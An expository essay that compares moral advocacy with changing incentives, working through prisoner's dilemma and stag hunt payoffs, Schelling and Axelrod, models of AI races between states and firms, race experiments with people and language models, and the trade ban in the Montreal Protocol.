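# Changing powerful actors' incentives compared with advocating good outcomes directly

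## Two ways to influence powerful actors

Someone who wants two rival firms to take more care with product safety can ask them to, or can make carelessness more expensive. Asking might mean writing to the directors, starting a petition, or giving a speech about the people who get hurt. Making carelessness more expensive might mean a law that requires each firm to pay for the injuries its products cause. Such a law would give even directors who care nothing for strangers a reason to pay for more tests, and those who do care would have less reason to worry that a careless rival will gain an advantage.

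Direct advocacy means openly asking actors, or those who can compel them, to bring about a stated good outcome because it is good. Landscape-shaping means changing the payoffs, options, information or rules that actors face, so that their own interests lead them to a good outcome. An actor is a decision-maker whose choices matter to the outcome, such as a state, a company or its leader. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is by the actor's own standards, which need not be selfish. For example, a government that wants clean rivers has a higher payoff when the rivers are clean.

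Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, examined rival firms that build artificial intelligence. They note that carelessness is expensive in most industries because customers avoid dangerous products, courts award damages and regulators step in. They argue that these pressures are weaker for AI because customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex system is, some of the harm falls on people who never bought the product, and a firm that slows down to run tests may lose the advantage of being first. They concede that being first may not be an advantage, since late entrants to a market often do better than pioneers.

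### Values, beliefs and facts

People who talk about "changing incentives" or "changing minds" often don't distinguish between an actor's values (what it wants), its beliefs (what it thinks will happen) and the facts it faces (what will actually happen, and what it is able to do). Economists similarly explain an action, commonly, by the person's preferences, beliefs and constraints. Bowles and Gintis, in *Social Preferences, Homo Economicus and Zoon Politikon*, define beliefs as a person's conception of how an act leads to an outcome.

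The director of one of the two firms may come to care more about injuries, which is a change of values. The director may instead learn from a report that accidents already cost the firm more than anyone had assumed, which is a change of beliefs. Or the legislature may double the damages, which is a change in the facts. The firm runs more tests in every case, but a new director would undo the first improvement, a contrary report the second, and a repeal the third.

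Direct advocacy mainly tries to change actors' values, while landscape-shaping mainly tries to change the facts they face. Both can involve changing beliefs. A report that helps a firm pursue its existing aims is part of the landscape, but the same report read out at a protest supports a moral appeal. *Framing AI strategy* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) makes a similar distinction. It lists ways AI companies can affect their rivals' beliefs separately from ways they can affect their rivals' incentives, and treats the spread of attitudes as a further route.

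Bowles and Gintis describe an experiment that gives some idea of how values and facts combine. The economists Fehr, Gächter and Kirchsteiger had 141 students play employers and employees for real money. An employer offered a wage and named a level of effort. An employee who accepted could then supply any level of effort without penalty, and never knew who the employer was. Purely self-interested employees would have supplied the minimum, and employers who foresaw this would have offered a wage of 1. Instead, employees earned 35 on average and worked harder for employers who had offered more, though most still delivered less than they had promised. The experimenters then changed the facts by letting employers spend 1 to raise or cut an employee's earnings by 2.5. The share of employees who fell short of their contracts dropped from 83 to 26 percent. Values had led students to do more than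 the minimum, and the new rule led them to do more still. The proportions are weak evidence about governments and large companies, because the participants were students playing for modest sums, but the experiment does count against assuming that only values or only facts matter.

The categories also overlap. Bowles and Chen (2025), in *Preferences, Beliefs and Behavior*, discuss cases in which material incentives affect what people want, so that a fine or a bonus changes values as well as facts. Askell and colleagues make a related point about their own method of analysing companies as if profit were their only motive. They do not believe that it is, and they warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling.

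The two approaches also overlap. When a group asks legislators to pass a pollution tax because cleaner air is good, it is advocating directly, but the tax, once passed, changes every factory owner's incentives. Treaties work the same way. It therefore helps to specify which actor one has in mind, since the same campaign can take a different approach to each. People who regard law as the decisive change use both approaches, because they rely on appeals to get laws passed. Companies do this too. In 2018, as Askell and colleagues recount, Microsoft called for regulation that would require firms, including itself, to invest in safeguards on facial recognition. Any one firm that invested in such safeguards alone might not recover the cost.

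### The basic game

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows why a firm might want a rule imposed on itself. Suppose firms A and B each choose between restraint (careful, slower development) and racing. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

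If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. Racing is therefore A's dominant choice, meaning it is best for A whatever B does. The table is symmetrical, so racing is dominant for B too, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3 if both had restrained.

Both firms racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by changing only its own choice. If one firm switched to restraint alone, its payoff would fall from 1 to 0. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either firm could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by racing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting (here, racing) whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection.

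Telling the firms that they would both be better off with restraint achieves nothing here, because they already know it. A promise doesn't help either, because even if A believes that B will restrain itself, A's best reply is still to race.

A change in the facts can help. If a regulator fines any firm that races, lowering its payoff by 2, then racing alone yields 2 and racing together yields −1, so restraint is dominant. Any fine above 1 has this effect. A change in values can also make restraint dominant, if each director counts the other firm's payoff at more than one third of their own. But either change has to reach both firms. If only A faces the fine, or only A's director changes values, A restrains and B races, so B collects 4 while A's own business gets 0. A large part of the difficulty of persuasion in this kind of game is that it usually reaches competitors one at a time, while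 a law normally reaches them all at once.

A smaller change to the payoffs can turn the game into a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody runs off after a rabbit. Suppose that racing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because customers shun a firm that cut corners when its rival didn't. A firm that expects its rival to show restraint now does best to do the same (3 against 2), and a firm that expects its rival to race does best to race (1 against 0). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, and which one results depends on what the firms believe about each other. Each should show restraint if it thinks the chance that the other will is better than one half. A credible assurance, which was useless in the prisoner's dilemma, can therefore lead both firms to show restraint.

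Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation between AI companies more likely. Four correspond to the four payoffs: a high reward for mutual restraint, a small loss from restraining alone, a small gain from racing alone, and a heavy shared loss when everyone races. The fifth, trust, is a belief rather than a payoff. Changing one condition is not always enough. If racing together becomes a disaster worth −1 and the other payoffs stay the same, the firms are in what game theorists call a game of chicken, where each still wants to race whenever it expects the other to hold back.

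### From Schelling to AI

The economist Thomas Schelling did much to bring this way of thinking into policy. *The strategy of conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) treats threats, promises and commitments as changes that a player makes to its own payoffs, by lowering some of them "visibly and irreversibly". In one example, a player attaches a penalty of 5 to one of its own moves. The opponent sees that the player will now avoid that move and adapts, so the player ends with a payoff of 5 instead of 2.

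Schelling applied the same reasoning to nuclear war. If whoever strikes first can destroy the other side's means of reply, each side has reason to strike for fear that the other is about to. The remedy is to remove the advantage of striking first, which larger arsenals can do. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one. Schelling calculates that an attacker needs a little over 200 missiles to reduce an arsenal of 200 below 100, more than 800 to do the same to an arsenal of 400, and more than 2,400 for an arsenal of 800. On these assumptions, two large arsenals are safer than two small ones, and a successful campaign for fewer missiles could have made a first strike more tempting.

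Changing an actor's incentives can serve bad purposes as well as good ones. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, notes that Schelling worked on stability and coercion at the same time. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Schelling advised President Kennedy in a memo to plan any use of nuclear weapons as a way to signal resolve and raise the risk. The American official Paul Nitze later objected that three weapons might be met with six, and six with twelve, until somebody decided to launch a full first strike. Schelling's ideas also reached the Johnson administration through his friend John McNaughton. On Gavin's account, they helped inspire the bombing of North Vietnam, which aimed to change the North's incentives rather than defeat its armies. Gavin counts the bombing among the most tragic operations in American military history.

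The political scientist Robert Axelrod (1984) gave a broader list of methods in *How to Promote Cooperation*, a chapter of *The Evolution of Cooperation*. He takes the point of view of a reformer who can alter the game, and recommends five methods: enlarging "the shadow of the future", changing the payoffs, teaching people to care about each other, teaching reciprocity, and improving the players' ability to recognise one another and what each has done.

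The first of these depends on repetition. In repeated meetings, a player using tit for tat cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. Axelrod's payoffs are those in the table above, except that defecting alone earns 5. If each round is worth 90 percent of the one before, steady cooperation with this player earns a total of 30 points and constant defection earns 14. If each round is worth only 30 percent of the one before, constant defection earns more, 5.4 points against 4.3. A reformer can therefore encourage cooperation by making dealings longer-lasting or more frequent, or by breaking a large bargain into small steps, as Henry Kissinger did with Israel's withdrawal from Sinai after the 1973 war.

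Axelrod remarks that people caught in a prisoner's dilemma tend to say "there ought to be a law". Changing payoffs is much of what laws do, and a small change can be enough if the game repeats. With the payoffs in the table above, cooperating with a tit-for-tat player is worthwhile when each round counts for at least a third as much as the one before. A fine of 0.5 for defecting is too small to make cooperation dominant in a single round, but it lowers that threshold to a sixth.

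Axelrod's list also includes teaching people to care about each other. Unlike fines and treaties, this changes people's values, which is part of what direct advocacy does. Axelrod calls it an excellent way to promote cooperation but sees a serious problem: selfish people can accept others' generosity and give nothing back. Generous people can protect themselves through reciprocity, by being generous only to those who return it, but this depends on knowing what the other side did. Axelrod notes that the difficulty of telling explosions from earthquakes was for years an obstacle to a complete ban on nuclear tests.

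Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, applied the approach to relations between states, which have no government above them to pass laws. Oye groups the ways of altering payoffs by how many states they require. One state can act alone, for example by buying defensive weapons instead of offensive ones (a suggestion of the political scientist Robert Jervis) or by stationing troops on an ally's exposed border, where the risk to them makes its promise to defend the ally more credible. However, a state that gives up its means of exploiting others often becomes easier to exploit. Two states can link one issue to another, or one can try to change how the other understands its interests, as American negotiators did when they explained the logic of mutual destruction to their Soviet counterparts in the arms talks of the early 1970s. Many states together can set up institutions that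 spread information and whose norms members may come to hold as their own. Oye's methods, too, include ways of changing facts, beliefs and values.

Oye also cautions that not every situation is a dilemma. Oye uses "harmony" for cases where neither side is tempted to cheat and each cooperates unprompted, and "deadlock" for cases where at least one side prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation. In deadlock there is no shared gain to protect, and neither assurances nor better monitoring will create one. Oye advises observers who see conflict to suspect deadlock first.

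Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) brought the argument to AI policy in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They object to sorting every danger into accidents and misuse, because both categories direct attention to the last person or machine in the chain. They suggest that asking why a slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the avalanche. Their main example is the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber self-driving car. The car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision, but engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

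An engineer who refused to disable the brake might have saved a life, so the case does not show that appeals to conscience are useless. The structural claim is that someone else under the same pressure would probably have made a similar trade-off, which a single crash cannot establish. Zwetsloot and Dafoe limit their strongest claim to situations that push actors into risky behaviour, where they say a coordinated change of structure is often the most effective policy and sometimes the only one. Such a change is demanding because the parties must share a view of the problem, agree on where to draw the lines, and have the technical means to monitor those lines and the political means to punish whoever crosses them.

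## Working out where the actors' interests lie

A measure that works in one game can be useless in another, so a reformer needs to know which game the actors are playing. A rough way to find out is to list the actors whose choices affect the outcome and the options each one has, then estimate how each actor values the possible results. The reformer can then identify the game these payoffs create and work out which payoff or belief would have to change, and by how much, before restraint became the better choice. Identifying the game and working out the change are mostly arithmetic, but the earlier steps take judgement.

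Even listing the actors can be difficult. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) studies the race to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every economically relevant field. It treats the race as a contest between two states because few countries have the necessary computing power and talent, but it concedes that a state is not a single decision-maker. An American president's party must win an election every four years, and a policy that serves the country over decades may cost it votes. Listing only "the United States" may therefore leave out the people whose payoffs matter most.

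Actors' statements about their preferences are useful but ambiguous. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if all his competitors were sure to join, and he replied "I think so". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed. Fudenberg and Koh infer that each firm would prefer to slow down, but only if its rivals do. However, the answers fit both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma. Firms in either game prefer a pause by everyone to a race by everyone, but in a prisoner's dilemma each would break the pause if it could. It would be more informative to ask whether a firm would keep to a pause that nobody could enforce.

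Spending is harder to fake than words, but it may reveal the aims of an actor other than the one being studied. Roussel and colleagues cite a commentator at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who warned that a pause by the United States alone would give China an enormous advantage. The commentator's evidence was that Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, had announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with over $53 billion of investment. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) had concluded that there was not yet a race to artificial general intelligence, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems and talent still moved between leading laboratories and countries. Both observations can be correct if Alibaba's aims differ from the Chinese government's, though evidence about investment goes out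 of date quickly, and this evidence is from 2025.

### Five factors in one comparison

Askell and colleagues express the choice between restraint and racing as a comparison of expected values. Let *a* be a firm's payoff if both firms show restraint, *b* its payoff if it restrains alone, *c* if it races alone and *d* if both race. Let *p* be the probability, in the firm's own estimation, that its rival will show restraint. Restraint is the better choice when

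*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Each of their five factors corresponds to one letter.

| Factor | Letter | Change that favours restraint | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* | Higher | A firm is open about its intentions and actions |
| Shared upside | *a* | Higher | Customers pay more for safe products |
| Low exposure | *b* | Higher | Customers pay a careful firm more even if its rival is careless |
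| Low advantage | *c* | Lower | Courts make a careless firm pay for the harm it does |
| Shared downside | *d* | Lower | A regulator fines careless firms even when all of them are careless |

In the basic game, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are 3, 0, 4 and 1. The left side of the inequality is 3*p* and the right side is 3*p* + 1, so restraint falls short by 1 at every level of trust.

The inequality also shows which payoff is more effective to raise. An extra point on *a*, the payoff from mutual restraint, counts only if the rival restrains, so it adds *p* to the expected payoff from restraint, while an extra point on *b*, the payoff from restraining alone, adds 1 − *p*. A firm that gives its rival a 20 percent chance of restraint would need more than 5 extra points on *a*, but just over 1.25 on *b*. At 80 percent, the two figures swap. When firms distrust each other, it therefore takes a smaller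 increase to protect a firm that restrains alone than to reward firms for restraining together.

If such protection raises *b* to 1.3, a firm that expects its rival to race will hold back, but it will race if it thinks the rival is more than about 23 percent likely to hold back. The firms are then playing a game of chicken, and Askell and colleagues warn that in games of this kind more trust can make cooperation less attractive.

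Most real measures change several of these variables at once. Liability for harm lowers both *c* and *d*. Close competition raises *c*, because a small lead is worth more, and may also lower *p*, because each firm knows that its rival faces the same temptation. Trust and payoffs also affect each other. If A learns that B now has more to gain from restraint, A has reason to trust B more, and B has reason to trust A more in return.

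Askell and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications. In practice, firms invest in safety by degrees, may neglect it unintentionally, and may disagree about whether a rival has kept an agreement. The inequality also leaves out repeated dealings, so it probably makes cooperation look harder than it is.

### When racing endangers everyone

The basic game leaves out the possibility that racing causes a disaster that harms both firms. Suppose that any racing, whether by one firm or by both, costs each firm 2 through shared danger. The payoffs become:

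| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

A now does better to restrain if B restrains (3 against 2), but still does better to race if B races (−1 against −2), so the game is a stag hunt. If *p* is the probability A assigns to B restraining, restraint has an expected value of 5*p* − 2 and racing has 3*p* − 1, so A does better to restrain when *p* is above 50 percent.

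Mutual racing is still an equilibrium, however great the danger. If any racing lowered each firm's payoff by 100, a 1 percent chance that the other firm would hold back would be enough for each to do the same. But if each firm were certain that the other would race, both would continue, because stopping alone would lower a firm's payoff from −99 to −100. A firm that stops alone gives up its share of the gains and is still exposed to the danger its rival creates.

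What matters is how much danger a firm's own racing adds. In the basic game a firm gains 1 by racing, whatever its rival does, so it holds back only when its own racing adds more than 1 to the danger that it bears itself. In the example, racing adds 2 if the rival restrains and nothing if the rival already races. Suppose instead that one racing firm costs each of them 2 and two racing firms cost each of them 3.5. Racing together now yields −2.5 and restraining alone yields −2, so restraint is dominant. There are four possibilities:

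| | Racing adds less than 1 if the rival races | Racing adds more than 1 if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Racing adds less than 1 if the rival restrains** | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
| **Racing adds more than 1 if the rival restrains** | Stag hunt | Restraint is dominant |

A second racing firm could roughly double the danger if every poorly tested system is a separate hazard. If the danger comes instead from whichever firm first builds a system that nobody can control, a firm that trails far behind may add little, except by making the leader hurry.

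### Actual and perceived payoffs

Actors respond to the payoffs they believe they and their rivals face. Suppose that both firms have the shared-danger payoffs, but each thinks the other ignores the danger and has the payoffs of the basic game. Each then expects the other to race, because racing is dominant in the basic game, and so each races too. To behave differently, each firm needs good evidence of what the other wants rather than a fine or a reward.

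The psychologist Scott Plous thought that the nuclear arms race had come to resemble this case. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1985), he used a survey of the United States Senate and answers from people standing in for the Soviet elite to question the usual description of the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. *The Nuclear Arms Race* (1993) describes the alternative as a "Perceptual Dilemma", in which each side most prefers mutual arms reductions and least wants to disarm while the other arms, but believes that the other would most like to arm alone. The evidence includes a survey in which members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset estimated the preferences of American and Soviet leaders.

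The surveys are weak evidence of what the leaders wanted. Senators have reason to say they favour disarmament, people standing in for Soviet leaders may misjudge them, and Australian and Israeli legislators could only report their impressions. The distinction between a perceptual dilemma and a prisoner's dilemma still matters for choosing a remedy, because exchanging assurances could end the former but would achieve nothing in the latter.

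Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum apply a similar idea to AI. They argue that by racing, a country changes the incentives its rival perceives, so a policy adopted out of fear of a race can start one. Under the payoffs they tentatively assign, racing is worthwhile only if the opponent races too, which makes the situation a stag hunt. They are more confident about the effect on perceptions than about these payoffs.

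Firms or governments can also disagree about how dangerous racing is. If A believes that racing lowers both sides' payoffs by 2 and B believes that it lowers them by 0.5, A sees a stag hunt and B sees a prisoner's dilemma. B will race, and if A understands B's view, A will race as well. Convincing the more cautious rival that the danger is even greater therefore does little good. The less cautious rival has to change its belief, and the more cautious one has to know that it has.

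### A race between two states

Roussel and colleagues ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interests. One state, the Frontrunner, may be ahead of the other, the Laggard. Each chooses once, either to pause or to race. Four variables describe their situation:

- The **capability gap** is the Frontrunner's lead in computing power, research and wealth.
- The **winner's advantage**, *W*, runs from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything).
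- The **cost of uncontrolled superintelligence**, *C*, is how bad a catastrophe would be, on a scale where a safe win is worth +1. A catastrophe gives both states −*C*.
- **Technological uncertainty**, σ, is how loosely capability and speed determine who wins.

The model assumes that a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a state that wins after pausing has none. With two equal states and σ at 0.1, a state that races against a pausing rival raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent, and the chance of catastrophe from zero to about 12 percent. As in the shared-danger example, the second racer adds much less danger than the first. If the rival is already racing, a state that joins in raises its own chance of winning from 18 to 50 percent, but the chance of catastrophe only from about 12 to 15 percent.

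The result is two thresholds for *C*. In a winner-takes-all race (*W* = 1) between two equal states, racing is dominant if *C* is below about 1.6, a case Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. If *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both equilibria, a case they call Trust. Above 8.9, pausing is dominant, a case they call Safe Harmony.

Their fourth world, Subversion, requires a clear lead. With a gap of 0.2, the Frontrunner has an 88 percent chance of winning if both states make the same choice. For values of *C* between about 1.4 and 3.6, the Frontrunner pauses because it will probably win anyway and would rather not risk a catastrophe. The Laggard races because a risky attempt is its best chance of winning. Above 3.6, both pause. A lead can therefore encourage or discourage restraint, depending on how much the Laggard fears a catastrophe.

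The appendix to the paper gives formulas for the thresholds, which make it possible to test the other assumptions. These are the results for two equal states:

| Assumptions | Mutual pausing becomes stable when *C* exceeds | Mutual racing stops being stable when *C* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1, 15% risk | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner's advantage cut to 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Uncertainty doubled to 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
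| Risk of 5%, with a smaller gain in speed | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Risk of 5%, with the same gain in speed | 6.8 | 32.1 |

In the model, a smaller prize for winning makes restraint easier. So does greater uncertainty, represented by σ, because racing then improves a state's chances of winning by less. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but the two states' chances of winning always add up to 100 percent, so one of them always succeeds. The variable therefore measures how unpredictable the winner is.

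The last two rows show how much depends on the 15 percent figure. The model ties speed to risk, so a less dangerous race is also slower. If a government believed it could get the full gain in speed at a 5 percent risk, a catastrophe would have to be about four times as bad before mutual pausing became stable.

Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of over 2,700 people, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. This supports the figure only loosely, because the survey concerned advanced AI in general, whereas the model requires an estimate of the extra risk from racing instead of pausing. The model also makes pausing look like it has few drawbacks, because it assumes that a mutual pause removes all the danger and doesn't reduce the value of the eventual win, however long the wait.

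Even an agreed figure of 15 percent might not deter a government. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In the model, *W* is high and *C* is low for these officials. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and the government institutes that followed. These show more concern, but not how governments weigh a catastrophe against defeat by a rival, and the thresholds depend on that comparison. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

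### A race between two firms

The second model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), concerns firms that can watch and respond to each other. They wrote it after several heads of AI companies called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up. Fudenberg and Koh ask when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to.

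At every moment, each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits could happen at any time. The rate at which it could happen, called the hazard, may increase as the leading firm moves further above the threshold. A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

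Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In one, both firms always race. In the other, equal firms advance to the threshold and then rise with it. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, while the leader decides whether and when to wait for it. Which pattern is an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard, a single number that summarises the danger of racing from the threshold onwards:

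- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting pacing is not.
- Between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, both are equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

These cutoffs depend on rates of profit growth. Suppose that racing instead of pacing adds 20 percentage points a year to a firm's profit growth if its rival keeps pacing, and 10 points if the rival races too. The cutoffs are then hazards of 10 and 20 percent a year. Below 10 percent, both firms earn more by racing than by pacing, even after allowing for disaster. Above 20 percent, a leader that slows to the safe speed gives up 20 points of growth but avoids a larger hazard, so it gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Between the cutoffs, each firm paces only if it expects the other to match its choice.

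Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs and so favours pacing, as does greater patience. Pacing also has to begin early enough. If the firms are already far above the threshold, the wait for safety to catch up is so long and dangerous that they prefer to keep racing, even under the pacing strategy.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that firms can hide their progress. New capabilities become visible and begin to affect profits and danger only when a firm deploys them, after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival notices, and it keeps that lead even if the rival races too. In the middle region, pacing can therefore last only if the delay is short enough. In the example above, if the hazard is constant and firms discount future profits at 30 percent a year, pacing can last with a delay of up to about six months at a hazard of 11 percent, and up to about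 three years at 15 percent. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can last with any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track a company's unreleased models could shorten the delay.

More transparency can sometimes do harm, however. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh analyse firms that can stop developing but can't start again, and that aren't sure whether their rival is rational or will race whatever happens. Every equilibrium ends in disaster when trust is low, but two rational firms will very probably stop when trust is high. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. Early stopping becomes stable again only once detection is fast enough.

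### Where the models differ

In both models, the same level of danger can support either restraint or racing, but restraint depends on different conditions. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state chooses once and cannot respond to its rival, so restraint depends on a high *C*. If *C* were 0, a catastrophe would be no worse than a complete defeat, and two equal states in a winner-takes-all race would both race. The firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* also lose nothing in a disaster beyond their future profits, but they can sustain pacing because each can see when the other breaks off and respond. The first model is probably the better guide for states that cannot observe each other, and raising their estimate of how bad a catastrophe would be is one of the few things that could help. For firms that can observe each other, shortening the delay before detection may be enough.

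The two models also treat a trailing competitor differently. In one, subversion is possible because a Laggard that races might win with an unsafe system. In the model of firms, only the most capable firm creates danger, so a follower can race to catch up without harming anyone, and a leader that waits for it may make restraint possible. This would not hold if a follower could cause a disaster with a less capable system.

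Neither model covers everything a reformer might change. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the safety threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do, so they gain nothing by moving staff from capabilities to safety research. Roussel and colleagues leave out the option of continuing more carefully, though they expect it would sometimes be the best choice. Both models also assume that the two sides agree about the size of the danger, which is often what the dispute is about.

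### Experiments with people and language models

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simplified AI race. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies, and 340 people completed the study. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was proportional to the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

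Players chose the unsafe option 56 percent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 percent or 90 percent, although the experimenters had predicted, before collecting the data, that people would play more safely at 90 percent. In a 10 percent condition that the experimenters added later, players chose the unsafe option 64 percent of the time. Players' general attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their unsafe choices.

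The design may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays safe, a player who also plays safe shares the prize and earns 59 units. One unsafe choice is enough to win the whole prize. Even in the 90 percent condition, that choice carries only a 10 percent risk of a setback and raises expected earnings to about 99 units. Raising the maximum from 60 to 90 percent therefore left players with a strong incentive to play unsafe, much as a fine that is too small would.

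Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people responded to their rivals. In a regression that controlled for race position and personal characteristics, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. The evidence is weaker for the effect in the paper's title, that falling behind leads to unsafe choices. This effect appears when both players had chosen safely in the previous round, and it is statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. These results are only suggestive, because the experimenters had not planned the tests in advance and earlier choices affect later ones in many ways. A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, so the experiment is better evidence of how people react to a competitor than of how they would treat a risk to everyone.

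In a follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56 percent of the time. GPT-5-nano chose it 17 percent of the time, Claude Opus 5 33 percent, GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent and three Gemini models between 73 and 83 percent. Even a model whose average was close to the human one did not play like a group of people. The human players showed all eleven patterns of play that the researchers identified, while most models showed only a few.

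It is also unclear how well language models understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among those they compared with people. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 percent. Models' choices also depend heavily on how the experimenter describes the actors they play. Changing the description of a company's executive from very cautious to very bold increased unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Simulations with language models are therefore a poor substitute for finding out what real actors want.

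## Changing payoffs through penalties, rewards and trade rules

In the basic game, any fine above 1 makes restraint dominant if a firm is sure to pay it. If the firm might escape, the expected penalty (the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it) must exceed 1. The fine must therefore exceed 4 if inspectors catch cheating a quarter of the time, and 10 if they catch it a tenth of the time. Better inspection can replace a heavier fine, which helps when the law limits fines or when a firm could not afford to pay more.

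A fine that exceeds the gain from cheating is often still too small, because the violator may not have to pay it. In its guidance on civil penalties, the US Coast Guard calls it "imperative that penalties exceed the economic benefits of noncompliance". But if a violation gains a shipowner 1 and the fine is 2, a one-in-four chance of paying makes the expected fine only 0.5, which is less than the gain.

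Suppose that, instead of fining anyone, a government gives each firm a benefit worth 1.5, such as a share in a public contract, but only when both show restraint. The payoffs become:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4.5, 4.5 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a stag hunt. If *p* is the probability, in A's view, that B will choose restraint, A expects 4.5*p* from restraint and 3*p* + 1 from racing, so A does better with restraint when *p* is above two-thirds. A larger benefit lowers this threshold, to one-half for a benefit of 2 and one-fifth for a benefit of 5. However, no benefit of this kind can rule out mutual racing, because a firm that chooses restraint alone never receives it.

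The fine and the benefit differ because of the conditions attached to them, not because one takes money and the other gives it. If the government paid more than 1 to any firm that held back, whatever its rival did, restraint would be dominant, as it is with a large enough fine. If only a rival that had held back could penalize a firm for racing, a penalty of 1.5 would produce a stag hunt with the same two-thirds threshold. Agreements between states usually rely on penalties imposed by their members, so a country that expects few others to join has little to fear from staying out.

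Penalties can also cost a government less than rewards. A fine that deters every firm costs little beyond inspections, while a reward that persuades every firm must be paid to all of them. *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas*, a modelling study, favours rewards while few parties cooperate and penalties once cooperation has reached a set level. It also notes that penalties are very hard to put into practice in international agreements.

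### A trade ban that nobody had to impose

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every country benefits from the ozone layer whether or not it gives up these chemicals, so each had some reason to let the others act. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) argues that the treaty addressed this problem mainly by banning members from trading the chemicals, or products containing them, with countries outside the treaty.

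A country that stayed out of the treaty would lose suppliers and customers, and it would lose more as other countries joined, so early membership was important. According to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*, only 46 countries ratified the treaty at first, but they included all the major producers, among them the United States, France, Germany and Japan. Every country had ratified it by 2009.

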